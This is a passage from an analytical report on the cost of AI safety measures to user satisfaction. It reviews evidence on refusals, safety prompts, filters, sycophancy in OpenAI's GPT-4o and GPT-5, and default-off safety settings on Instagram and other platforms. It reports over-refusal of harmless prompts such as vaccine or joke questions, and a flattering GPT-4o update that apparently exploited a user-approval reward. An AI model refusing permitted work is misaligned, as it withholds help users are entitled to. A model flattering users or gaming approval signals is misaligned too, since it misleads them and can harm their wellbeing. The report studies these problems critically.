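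*Mistral 7B* (2023), a report on an open model from the company Mistral, gives a direct example of a weak safe version. On MT-Bench, the conversation test, the model scored 6.84 out of 10 with no system prompt, 6.38 with Llama 2's safety prompt, and 6.58 with a safety prompt that Mistral wrote. The safety tax was therefore 0.46 points with Llama 2's prompt and 0.26 with Mistral's. Each score is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of at most 0.07, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

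However, MT-Bench doesn't measure safety, and Mistral's prompt may have reduced the score less because it restrained the model less. On XSTest, the model with no system prompt fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. Mistral's prompt made it safer but raised full refusals of safe prompts to 9.6%.

The same instruction can also have very different effects on different models. Cui and colleagues told four models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones in the hard subset. Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the harmful prompts but only 10% more of the harmless ones. A researcher who tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo would have concluded that the instruction wasn't worth using.

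### A filter that became cheaper

A separate filter can improve without any change to the model it protects. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing to run. The version Anthropic described in early 2025 raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the assistant by 23.7%.

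The successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It runs a check that takes little computing on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. With other changes, this reduced the filter's computing to about a fortieth of what running one large classifier on every exchange would take. The 2025 figure is an increase in refusals and the 2026 figure is a rate, so they aren't strictly comparable, but refusals clearly fell. An estimate based on the prototype would have greatly overstated the refusals and computing that the same kind of protection now involves.

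### How the wording of a refusal affects users

A model can decline well or badly even when it is right to decline. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot responses each. Participants read a question, imagined having a harmless or malicious motive for asking it, and then saw one of five kinds of response that GPT-4o had written in advance: full answers, flat refusals ("I can't answer that"), refusals with a reason, redirections to a safer topic, and partial answers that gave general information without useful detail.

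The table shows the average ratings for full answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and how far the other responses moved them.

| Response | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | −1.41 | −1.42 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −3.08 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.79 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
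| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −3.68 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

A study that tested only flat refusals would have found that declining reduces satisfaction by 3.45 points. Partial answers avoided 59% of that loss, while refusals that gave a reason avoided 22%.

The 20 questions all looked harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?" and a question about the benefits of a balanced diet. Refusing to explain vaccines is an obvious mistake, so the study mostly measures how people react to over-refusal. It can't show whether partial answers would withhold the right details from someone asking about explosives. The partial answers were also deliberately vague and included no notice that information had been left out. A developer might reject this approach as dishonest even if users like it.

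Adding up the terms of Zheng and colleagues' more detailed regression shows that a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points among participants with a harmless motive and by about 3.0 among those with a malicious one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that motive made little difference to the ratings, but by these estimates refusals most annoyed the people whom the chatbot had no reason to refuse. A developer could therefore reduce dissatisfaction by judging intent more accurately as well as by writing better refusals.

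GPT-5's response to the firework question falls between these categories. It openly declined to give the figures, as a redirection does, but it offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit diagram without numbers. The example redirection in Zheng and colleagues' definitions only offers "some general resources" on a safer topic, so a carefully written redirection may achieve more than their results suggest.

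Training may push models towards the responses that users like least. The six reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked partial answers below every other form of refusal. Researchers also disagree about which refusals are worst. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-step severity scale that rates a refusal citing policy as more severe than one with little explanation, but Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred refusals that gave a reason.

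### Refusals beside a rival's answer

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied refusals of users' own requests. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch used a trained classifier to find refusals in 49,938 of these comparisons.

Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, lost 51% and tied 41%, and they won only 4% against ordinary answers. Refusals based on a lack of ability or information won 16%. After adjusting for response length and which models were competing, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points.

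This comparison is harsh on a safe model because the user sees its refusal beside another model's answer, which may contain the harmful material that the safe model withheld. If someone asks for help with a crime and votes for the model that provides it, the lost vote hurts the developer of the safe model but is hardly a fault in the safeguard.

Many of the refusals were probably unnecessary, though. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of the time on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. A missing flag doesn't prove that a prompt is harmless, but the 8% average win rate mixes justified refusals with mistaken ones.

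Pasch counted a response as a refusal even if it suggested alternatives, so the refusals include both blunt and considerate ones. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, and those closer in meaning to the user's prompt also did slightly better. Answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for refusals. The prompts may have differed between the two groups, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

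A follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, with no such gap for refusals due to technical limits. A team that relies on AI judges could therefore underestimate how much its model's refusals annoy people.

Human satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of quality. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment on refusals due to inability, in which participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. For a chatbot that refused only occasionally, explaining the refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction across all its responses was still slightly lower than for a chatbot that never refused.

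### Whether people stay after a refusal

Most chatbot users don't see a rival's answer, so their reaction to a refusal may be milder. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether they continue the conversation after a refusal. A company would find it hard to run an experiment on this because it would have to answer risky requests on purpose. Kireyev instead used the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it.

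Kireyev compared conversations with near-identical first prompts in the records of two public chat services, and adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompt. The target was the average effect on the conversations in which the model did refuse:

effect = E[Y(refused) − Y(answered), given that the model refused]

Y is 1 if the user sends another message and 0 if not. A value of −0.10 means a refusal lowers the chance of another message by 10 percentage points. The estimate is sound only if the adjustment accounts for everything that affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. For example, a jailbreak attempt that the method fails to recognise could bias the estimate.

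Data for 13 combinations of model and user group were good enough for precise estimates. In seven of them, Kireyev found that refusals lowered the chance that a user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

The choice of comparison made a large difference. For Koala-13B, an early open model, people who met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than people who got an answer. After adjustment, the gap was 3 points and no longer statistically significant. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so the raw gap overstated the effect of refusal.

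The effect of refusals also depends on who the users are. A refusal by the same GPT-4o model lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. Users who continue may still be dissatisfied. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

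Kireyev compared short and long refusals from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Short refusals lowered the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. The model may have given longer refusals to different kinds of request, so length alone may not explain the difference. But longer refusals also did better in Chatbot Arena.

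## Do users like safer assistants less, and can A/B tests tell?

Most chatbot conversations contain no refusal, but a model can flatter the user in any of them. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with users or praise them more than the facts justify. Developers treat it as a safety problem because a sycophantic model may encourage a delusion or a reckless decision. If people enjoy the agreement, a model that disagrees when it should may satisfy them less, and that loss would be a safety tax. The best-known evidence for such a tax comes from OpenAI, which released an unusually flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025 after a favourable A/B test and withdrew it within days.

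### The update that test users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a new reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

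An invented example shows how a new signal can tip a model's behaviour. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. Honest criticism scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for predicted approval, while praise scores 0.6 and 0.95. If w is the weight on approval, then:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

When the weight w is 0.2, criticism scores 0.80 and praise 0.67, so training favours criticism. When w is 0.5, criticism scores 0.65 and praise about 0.78, so training favours praise. The switch happens at about 0.35, and a developer who raised w gradually might see little warning before then. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects the approval signal was too easy for the model to exploit. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer.

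OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, but none of the tests it required before launch measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that users liked the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and completed the launch on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

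*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate updates and A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said users preferred the responses of a candidate called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

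The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

### What HH's win can show

OpenAI has not published the size of HH's lead, the number of users in the test, how long it ran or how the other candidates behaved. The published accounts are equally consistent with a lead of half a percentage point and a lead of ten points.

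Even a large lead for HH would not show how much honesty lowers user satisfaction, because HH differed from the other candidates in more than flattery. The engineers had varied the training recipes to improve science, coding and qualities that are harder to define, such as intuition. Lambert raises the possibility that HH was a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

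A test can also overstate how much users like flattery if the flattering model is warmer. Suppose the average satisfaction scores are 60 for a cool, candid model, 72 for a warm, candid one and 74 for a warm, flattering one. The flattering model leads the cool one by 14 points, but 12 of those come from warmth. The attainable tax on candour is 2 points, and a company can measure that only by building and testing the warm, candid model. The published accounts don't show whether OpenAI's handful of candidates included one.

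The rollback doesn't provide the missing comparison either. OpenAI returned users to GG, a version from late March, partly to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. So users moved from a very flattering model to a somewhat less flattering one.

The A/B test may also have been right about what most people liked. The complaints after launch came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not be typical. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But it published no figures showing that satisfaction with HH had fallen.

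### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic by rewarding responses with low sycophancy scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on a fixed set of messages that might provoke flattery, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. If OpenAI used the same measure in training and in these tests, the model may have learned to score well with responses that people would still find sycophantic. Still, the A/B results suggest that sycophancy also fell in ordinary conversations.

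OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) acknowledges that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction, then says that the company more than halved sycophancy "while also delivering other measurable gains". It gives no satisfaction figure. OpenAI's A/B tests normally record ratings and usage, so the tests behind the 69% and 75% figures probably produced some evidence about satisfaction, but the company released only the sycophancy results.

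A satisfaction figure would still have been hard to interpret. With web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and OpenAI also reported improvements in coding, writing and health advice. Those gains could have hidden a drop in satisfaction from reduced flattery. GPT-5 also used fewer emojis and was less effusive, which could have made the drop look larger than it was.

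After the launch, some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon adjusted it. According to Search Engine Journal, Altman posted that "most users should like GPT-5 better soon" and that the real solution was to let people customise ChatGPT's style. OpenAI evidently thought it could change the model's manner quickly without fully restoring GPT-4o's behaviour.

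In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

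The message is good evidence of what a senior executive believed, and Turley had access to data that outsiders lack. But it doesn't isolate the effect of safety. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in safety, tone and ability, and rival chatbots were improving at the same time. Many of the people judging GPT-5 had spent months with GPT-4o, so some of their disappointment may have been at losing a familiar product, which new users would not have felt.

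### What experiments offered as the alternative

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in three randomized experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated the quality of its responses 0.46 points higher and their willingness to use it again 0.61 points higher.

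The less sycophantic version in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues was harsh. Its instructions were to treat every user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", although the researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes in which some participants may have behaved well. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. A loss of about half a point is surprisingly small for such a harsh version. An assistant that criticised users only when they deserved it would probably lose less.

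*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a fair alternative. The researchers gave three versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone, but one affirmed the user's views, one stayed impartial and one challenged the user. In a test, 500 people each talked briefly with all three about a personal situation and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. That is a majority, so it would have won even if all the other votes had gone to a single version.

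People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that the preference is real but concerns how the conversation feels. However, the neutral version may have been colder than intended. Ibrahim and colleagues produced it by having a second AI call strip validating language from each reply, which could easily have removed sympathy along with agreement.

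Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also included an ordinary model with no special instructions. They asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Besides the ordinary version, there was an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. The table shows how often each version accepted a user's questionable assumptions, how often its final answer was correct after a simulated user argued for a wrong one, and how much more satisfied participants were with it than with the objective version, on a five-point scale.

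| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | – |
| Ordinary model | 50% | 60% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.52 |

Making the ordinary model more sycophantic did not detectably raise satisfaction, although with about 50 people per version the experiment could have missed a small gain. Making it less sycophantic lowered satisfaction by 0.64 points. These participants seem to have wanted about as much agreeableness as the ordinary model already supplied.

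The 0.64 points may overstate the tax on accuracy. The ordinary model's manner came from OpenAI's training, while the objective version's came from a prompt that Naveed and Fain wrote. They report no attempt to tune that prompt for satisfaction, and they acknowledge they cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four versions, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly.

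### Warmth without agreement

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) separated the effects of tone and agreement by varying them independently in an experiment with 224 people, who discussed self-driving cars with GPT-4o. The model either adopted the participant's view or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. The table shows how participants rated each version's authenticity on a seven-point scale.

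| | Adopted the user's view | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the tone was complimentary, participants found the balanced version more authentic than the agreeing one. The version that both praised people and agreed with them scored lowest of the four, and one participant compared it to a "yes man". Authenticity was associated with trust and willingness to use the assistant again. This is the best evidence here that a warm assistant can be appealing without flattering people.

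This evidence is limited, though. Balanced replies irritated people more than agreeing ones did, whatever the tone, so authenticity explains only part of how users react. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for friendliness and similar qualities and the neutral versions 4.81. The topic was self-driving cars, and most people have less at stake in that than in a quarrel with a partner.

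*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports similar results from a study in which people rated chatbots on three parts of sycophancy. Trust was lower when a chatbot seemed obsequious and higher when it seemed excited, while uncritical agreement had almost no association with trust. These correlations can't establish cause, but they suggest that enthusiasm and fawning have opposite effects, which a single sycophancy score would hide.

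In one of their experiments with written scenarios, Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the reply. A friendly, humanlike style had no significant effect on ratings of quality or on willingness to return, and people preferred the sycophantic replies in either style. This is less encouraging for designers who hope that warmth will make up for disagreement, but the non-sycophantic replies again told people that they were in the wrong. Warmth may do more to soften a balanced answer than a condemnation.

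Across these studies, people tend to prefer agreement to the alternatives tested, particularly when they discuss their own lives. The preference is modest, and the alternatives were mostly harsh, stripped of sympathy or written with little tuning. No study had users choose between a flattering assistant and a candid one that its designers had worked equally hard to make likeable.

### Early results and late results

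Short tests can mislead in other ways even when the versions are well matched. People may enjoy a new manner at first and tire of it later, which is known as a novelty effect. Suppose a flattering model's lead in satisfaction over a candid one in week t, counting from zero, is:

lead = −2 + 8 × 0.5ᵗ

The flattering model leads by 6 points in the first week and 2 in the second. The models tie in the third week, and the candid model is ahead after that. A two-week A/B test would show the flattering model ahead by an average of 4 points, while a twelve-week test would show it behind by an average of 0.7.

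A month-long experiment found a decline of this kind, though not a reversal. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 1,996 people talked with chatbots that either sought a relationship with the user or avoided one. The researchers controlled this trait with steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Participants rated the model after each conversation, about 19 times each on average. In the first conversation, they found the relationship-seeking version more engaging by 11 points out of 100. That advantage shrank over the month, but the relationship-seeking version still had higher ratings averaged over the whole period. The researchers concluded that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, "systematically overestimate" long-term approval.

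Ibrahim and colleagues found no such fading for sycophancy. They assigned 1,364 people to one of their three versions or to no AI, and those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. From the start, people felt better understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one, and the gap grew. They also continued to find it more helpful. At least some of the preference therefore lasts for weeks, so it isn't purely a novelty effect.

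The two results are compatible, because seeking a relationship is different from affirming someone's views. A person may tire of a chatbot that acts like a companion but still enjoy hearing that they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so the versions they compared differed more than they would in everyday use. They also paid participants a bonus for completing every session, so the study can't show who would have come back unpaid.

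Novelty can also lower users' ratings of a safer model. People who were used to GPT-4o may have found GPT-5 cold at first and then adjusted to it. If so, a survey during launch week would have overstated the lasting loss of satisfaction.

Longer tests have their own problem, because using a product can change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers caution that participants made this choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted. If it does last, rising use over several months could reflect habit as well as satisfaction.

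Test results also depend on what users are asked. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared a model's original answers to personal questions with those of a retrained version. When asked simply which answers they preferred, people favoured the originals. Thumbs-up buttons record this kind of preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, people chose the retrained model's answers more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

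### When harm counts as success

Some measures of user approval go up because a safeguard is missing. By April 2025, OpenAI was treating the rate at which people return to ChatGPT daily or weekly as an important measure. People may return because the tool is useful or because they have come to depend on it, and a higher rate counts as success either way. Earlier research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, had given some warning of this. The heaviest users of ChatGPT had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is only a correlation, which could arise because troubled people use chatbots more.

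Randomised studies give firmer evidence that approval and harm can rise together. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people who used the sycophantic version rated their conversations more highly than people who used the neutral version, but were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The difference in satisfaction is small, and an A/B test that recorded only activity inside the app would have missed it.

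Other harms fall on people who aren't in the test and so can't rate the assistant. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, the sycophantic version made participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. In their written scenarios, participants imagined being in a conflict, read a reply from the AI and wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

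Rare harms are hard to detect even when a company looks for them. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 of them. If a flattering version raised the rate by a fifth, its group would include about 84. The difference of 14 is little more than one standard error, so the test would probably not detect the increase. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same increase would affect about 112,000 more people.

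After the April rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch if indirect measurements or testers' judgement indicate a problem, even when the A/B results look good.

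## What does low use of a safe setting show if it is hidden or off by default?

The number of people who use an optional safety feature is a poor measure of how many want it, although companies often judge such features this way. To count as a user, someone has to know that the setting exists, find it, switch it on and keep it on.

Suppose a chatbot has a setting that makes it flag uncertain answers, and 60% of users would prefer the setting on if they all tried the chatbot both ways. But the company turns the setting off by default and puts it three menus deep. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 users, using invented rates.

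| Step | Share who get through | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| Would prefer the setting | 60% | 600 |
| Know that it exists | 40% | 240 |
| Find it | 50% | 120 |
| Switch it on | 60% | 72 |
| Keep it on | 60% | 43 |

Each percentage applies to the people left in the row above, so the shares multiply:

use = 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 4.3%

A company that took 4.3% as the level of demand would underestimate it by a factor of about 14, even though no step stopped more than 60% of the people who reached it. Some of the people who dropped out at the last step may not have chosen to, because an update or a new phone could have reset the switch.

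Now suppose the company ships the same setting switched on. The 400 users who would prefer it off have to get through the same four steps to turn it off. At the same rates, 29 of them succeed, so 97.1% of users have the setting on, although nobody's preferences have changed. In this example, only 7.2% of users would have the setting on if it were off by default, even if all of them wanted it, and 92.8% would have it on if it were on by default, even if none of them did.

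### How strong are defaults?

Part of that difference comes from the default effect. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If two options would otherwise be equally popular, a shift of that size means about 63% of people choose an option when it is preselected and about 37% when the other one is. Columbia Business School's summary of the study puts the average advantage of a preselected option at 27 percent, which agrees with this calculation.

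The effect of defaults varies widely from case to case. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, notes that the studies had an I² of 98%, meaning that nearly all the variation in their results reflected real differences rather than chance. Many found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. White's own research suggests that defaults matter less when people have longer to decide, so a pop-up that someone wants to dismiss may have a larger default effect than a settings page they read at leisure.

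Publication bias may also have inflated the average, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. The dispute is mainly about nudges in general, which include defaults, reminders and other changes to how people encounter a choice. A meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects had found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed those results. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives that paper's corrected average as 0.04 and another team's as roughly zero. The Behavioral Scientist reports a higher corrected average, 0.12, for the group of nudges that includes defaults. In the two-option example, that would mean a gap of about 5 percentage points instead of 27.

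These corrections don't settle the size of default effects, because neither team re-analysed the 58 default studies. The bloggers at Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also object to averaging such different nudges. In a reply on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agreed that the differences between studies are an important issue.

Use of a hidden setting can be much lower than any of these averages would predict. When an experiment shows people two options and preselects one, everyone knows about both and can see where to click. Many people using a real product never learn that the hidden setting exists, or never find it.

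### Instagram's break reminders and teen accounts

Instagram's Take a Break feature suggests that teenagers pause after scrolling for a set time. Meta, which owns Instagram, launched it in December 2021 as an option that teenagers had to switch on, and turned it on by default for them in September 2024. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes an internal document, shown in court by US states suing the company, that recorded 1.8% of teenagers using the feature at one point. Mosseri's explanation was that "Most teens didn't want it," according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

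The usage figures can't show how many teenagers wanted the reminders. In a blog post at the launch, Mosseri had written that more than 90% of teenagers who switched them on in early tests kept them on. If 1.8% were using the feature and 90% of those who tried it had kept it, only about 2% had ever switched it on. Perhaps few teenagers wanted the reminders, or perhaps 40% would have wanted them but only one in twenty of those switched them on.

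Some of the testimony supports the second possibility. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* covers Quiet Mode, a similar feature that silences late-night notifications and reached 8.7% of teenagers. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that the setting was hard to find in the app. Instagram's director of product design conceded that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" if such tools were not on by default. Still, Mosseri may be right about many teenagers. A pop-up that interrupts scrolling is easy to dislike, and the 90% figure comes from volunteers, who probably liked the idea more than most.

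Volichenko's team had asked Meta to switch Take a Break on for younger teenagers. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, the company refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics track how long and how often people use Meta's products. When only about 2% of teenagers used the reminders, the feature could hardly affect the averages, so low use hid its effect on Meta's metrics as well as any benefit to teenagers. Less scrolling is a commercial loss for Meta, but it doesn't show that teenagers are less satisfied, because the feature is meant to reduce scrolling.

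The 2024 change was part of Teen Accounts, a set of restrictions that Meta applies to teenagers automatically, including private profiles, limits on who can send messages, and reminders to leave the app after 60 minutes. In April 2025, Instagram described the accounts as "well-received" and reported that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. But users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them, so a 14-year-old who dislikes the restrictions may keep them because a parent said no or because asking would start an argument. The share of 16- and 17-year-olds who keep the restrictions would be more informative, because they can change the settings themselves.

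A default effect of average size, 0.68 standard deviations, would raise use from 1.8% to only about 8%, far short of 97%. The rest of the gap has to come from other differences, such as the difficulty of finding the old setting and the need for a parent's permission. The two figures also describe different things, because a teenager could dislike the reminders but keep the whole set of restrictions for the private profile.

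Meta has since agreed to more defaults of this kind in a settlement with US states. One is a two-hour daily limit that Meta says teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission. A high retention rate for that limit would have the same weakness as the 97%. In its comments on the settlement, the Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that oversight should check whether the changes work as well as whether Meta has made them.

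### A feed that did not stay selected

A dispute in the Netherlands concerned the last of the four steps, keeping a setting on. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires the largest online platforms to offer a version of each recommender system (the software that selects and ranks posts) that does not rely on profiling users. Facebook and Instagram had such a feed, but Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group that sued Meta, said the company had hidden it behind a logo. People who chose it lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed each time they opened.

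On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken the law. The court considered the resetting a "dark pattern", a design that undermines users' choices, because having to choose again each time wears people down (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). It ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices and make the feed easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

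Usage figures are especially misleading when a setting resets. Suppose someone always prefers the feed without profiling but reselects it in only one session out of five. Meta's records would show that person using the profiled feed 80% of the time, as if they mostly preferred it. Because the feed without profiling lacked a message button, someone who liked it might also have switched back just to reach their messages.

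Meta appealed, and the appeal court suspended the orders until the end of 2025. The company changed the apps on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users did not yet have the new version, and Meta expected them to wait until mid-March. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta had by then withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the law, though it planned to contest the finding in separate proceedings. The judges also rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint about the small arrow that opens the choice of feeds in Instagram's iPhone app. They thought users would recognise the arrow as a common menu symbol, so a setting that takes an extra tap to reach isn't necessarily hidden.

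Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. Bits of Freedom's August 2026 update, *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's"), reported that the company appeared to be following all the orders and that the case was still pending.

The courts ruled on the design of the choice, so it is still unclear how many people want the other feed. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, asks whether users will use the control now that they have it. Meta could help answer that by comparing how often Dutch users chose and kept the feed before and after January 2026. It could also compare the 4% who still had the old version with everyone else, if the two groups were otherwise similar. Much higher use with the new design would show that the old one had held use down. Only slightly higher use would be some evidence of weak demand, although many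 people might still not know about the feed.

Bell (2026) reports in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* that Meta has let American teenagers opt out of Instagram's algorithm as part of its settlement with the states. If few of them opt out in the first months, we will need to know how many have seen the option to interpret the low uptake.

### Parental controls and filters for developers

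When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a parent and a teenager each needed an account, and one had to accept the other's invitation to link them. Suppose 60% of parents would want the controls, half of those know about them, 40% of that group send an invitation, and half of the teenagers accept. Only 6% of parents would then use the controls, a tenth of those who want them. If take-up were used to measure demand, a teenager's refusal would count as low demand even though the parent wanted the controls.

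Companies don't always make it easy to find out how many people use a setting. SBS reports that when a lawyer asked Mosseri about Instagram's parental controls, he could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts that use them.

Defaults also affect developers who build products on someone else's model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model. Google's Gemini API has adjustable filters for categories such as harassment and dangerous content. By 2025, those filters blocked nothing by default in newer Gemini models, though Google always blocked some material, such as content that endangers children. The Azure OpenAI service applied its filters by default, and developers needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off.

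The number of active filters would probably be far higher among Microsoft's customers than among Google's, even if both groups of developers wanted the same protection. It also wouldn't measure what users of the finished products want, because developers choose for them.

### Low use of GPT-4o

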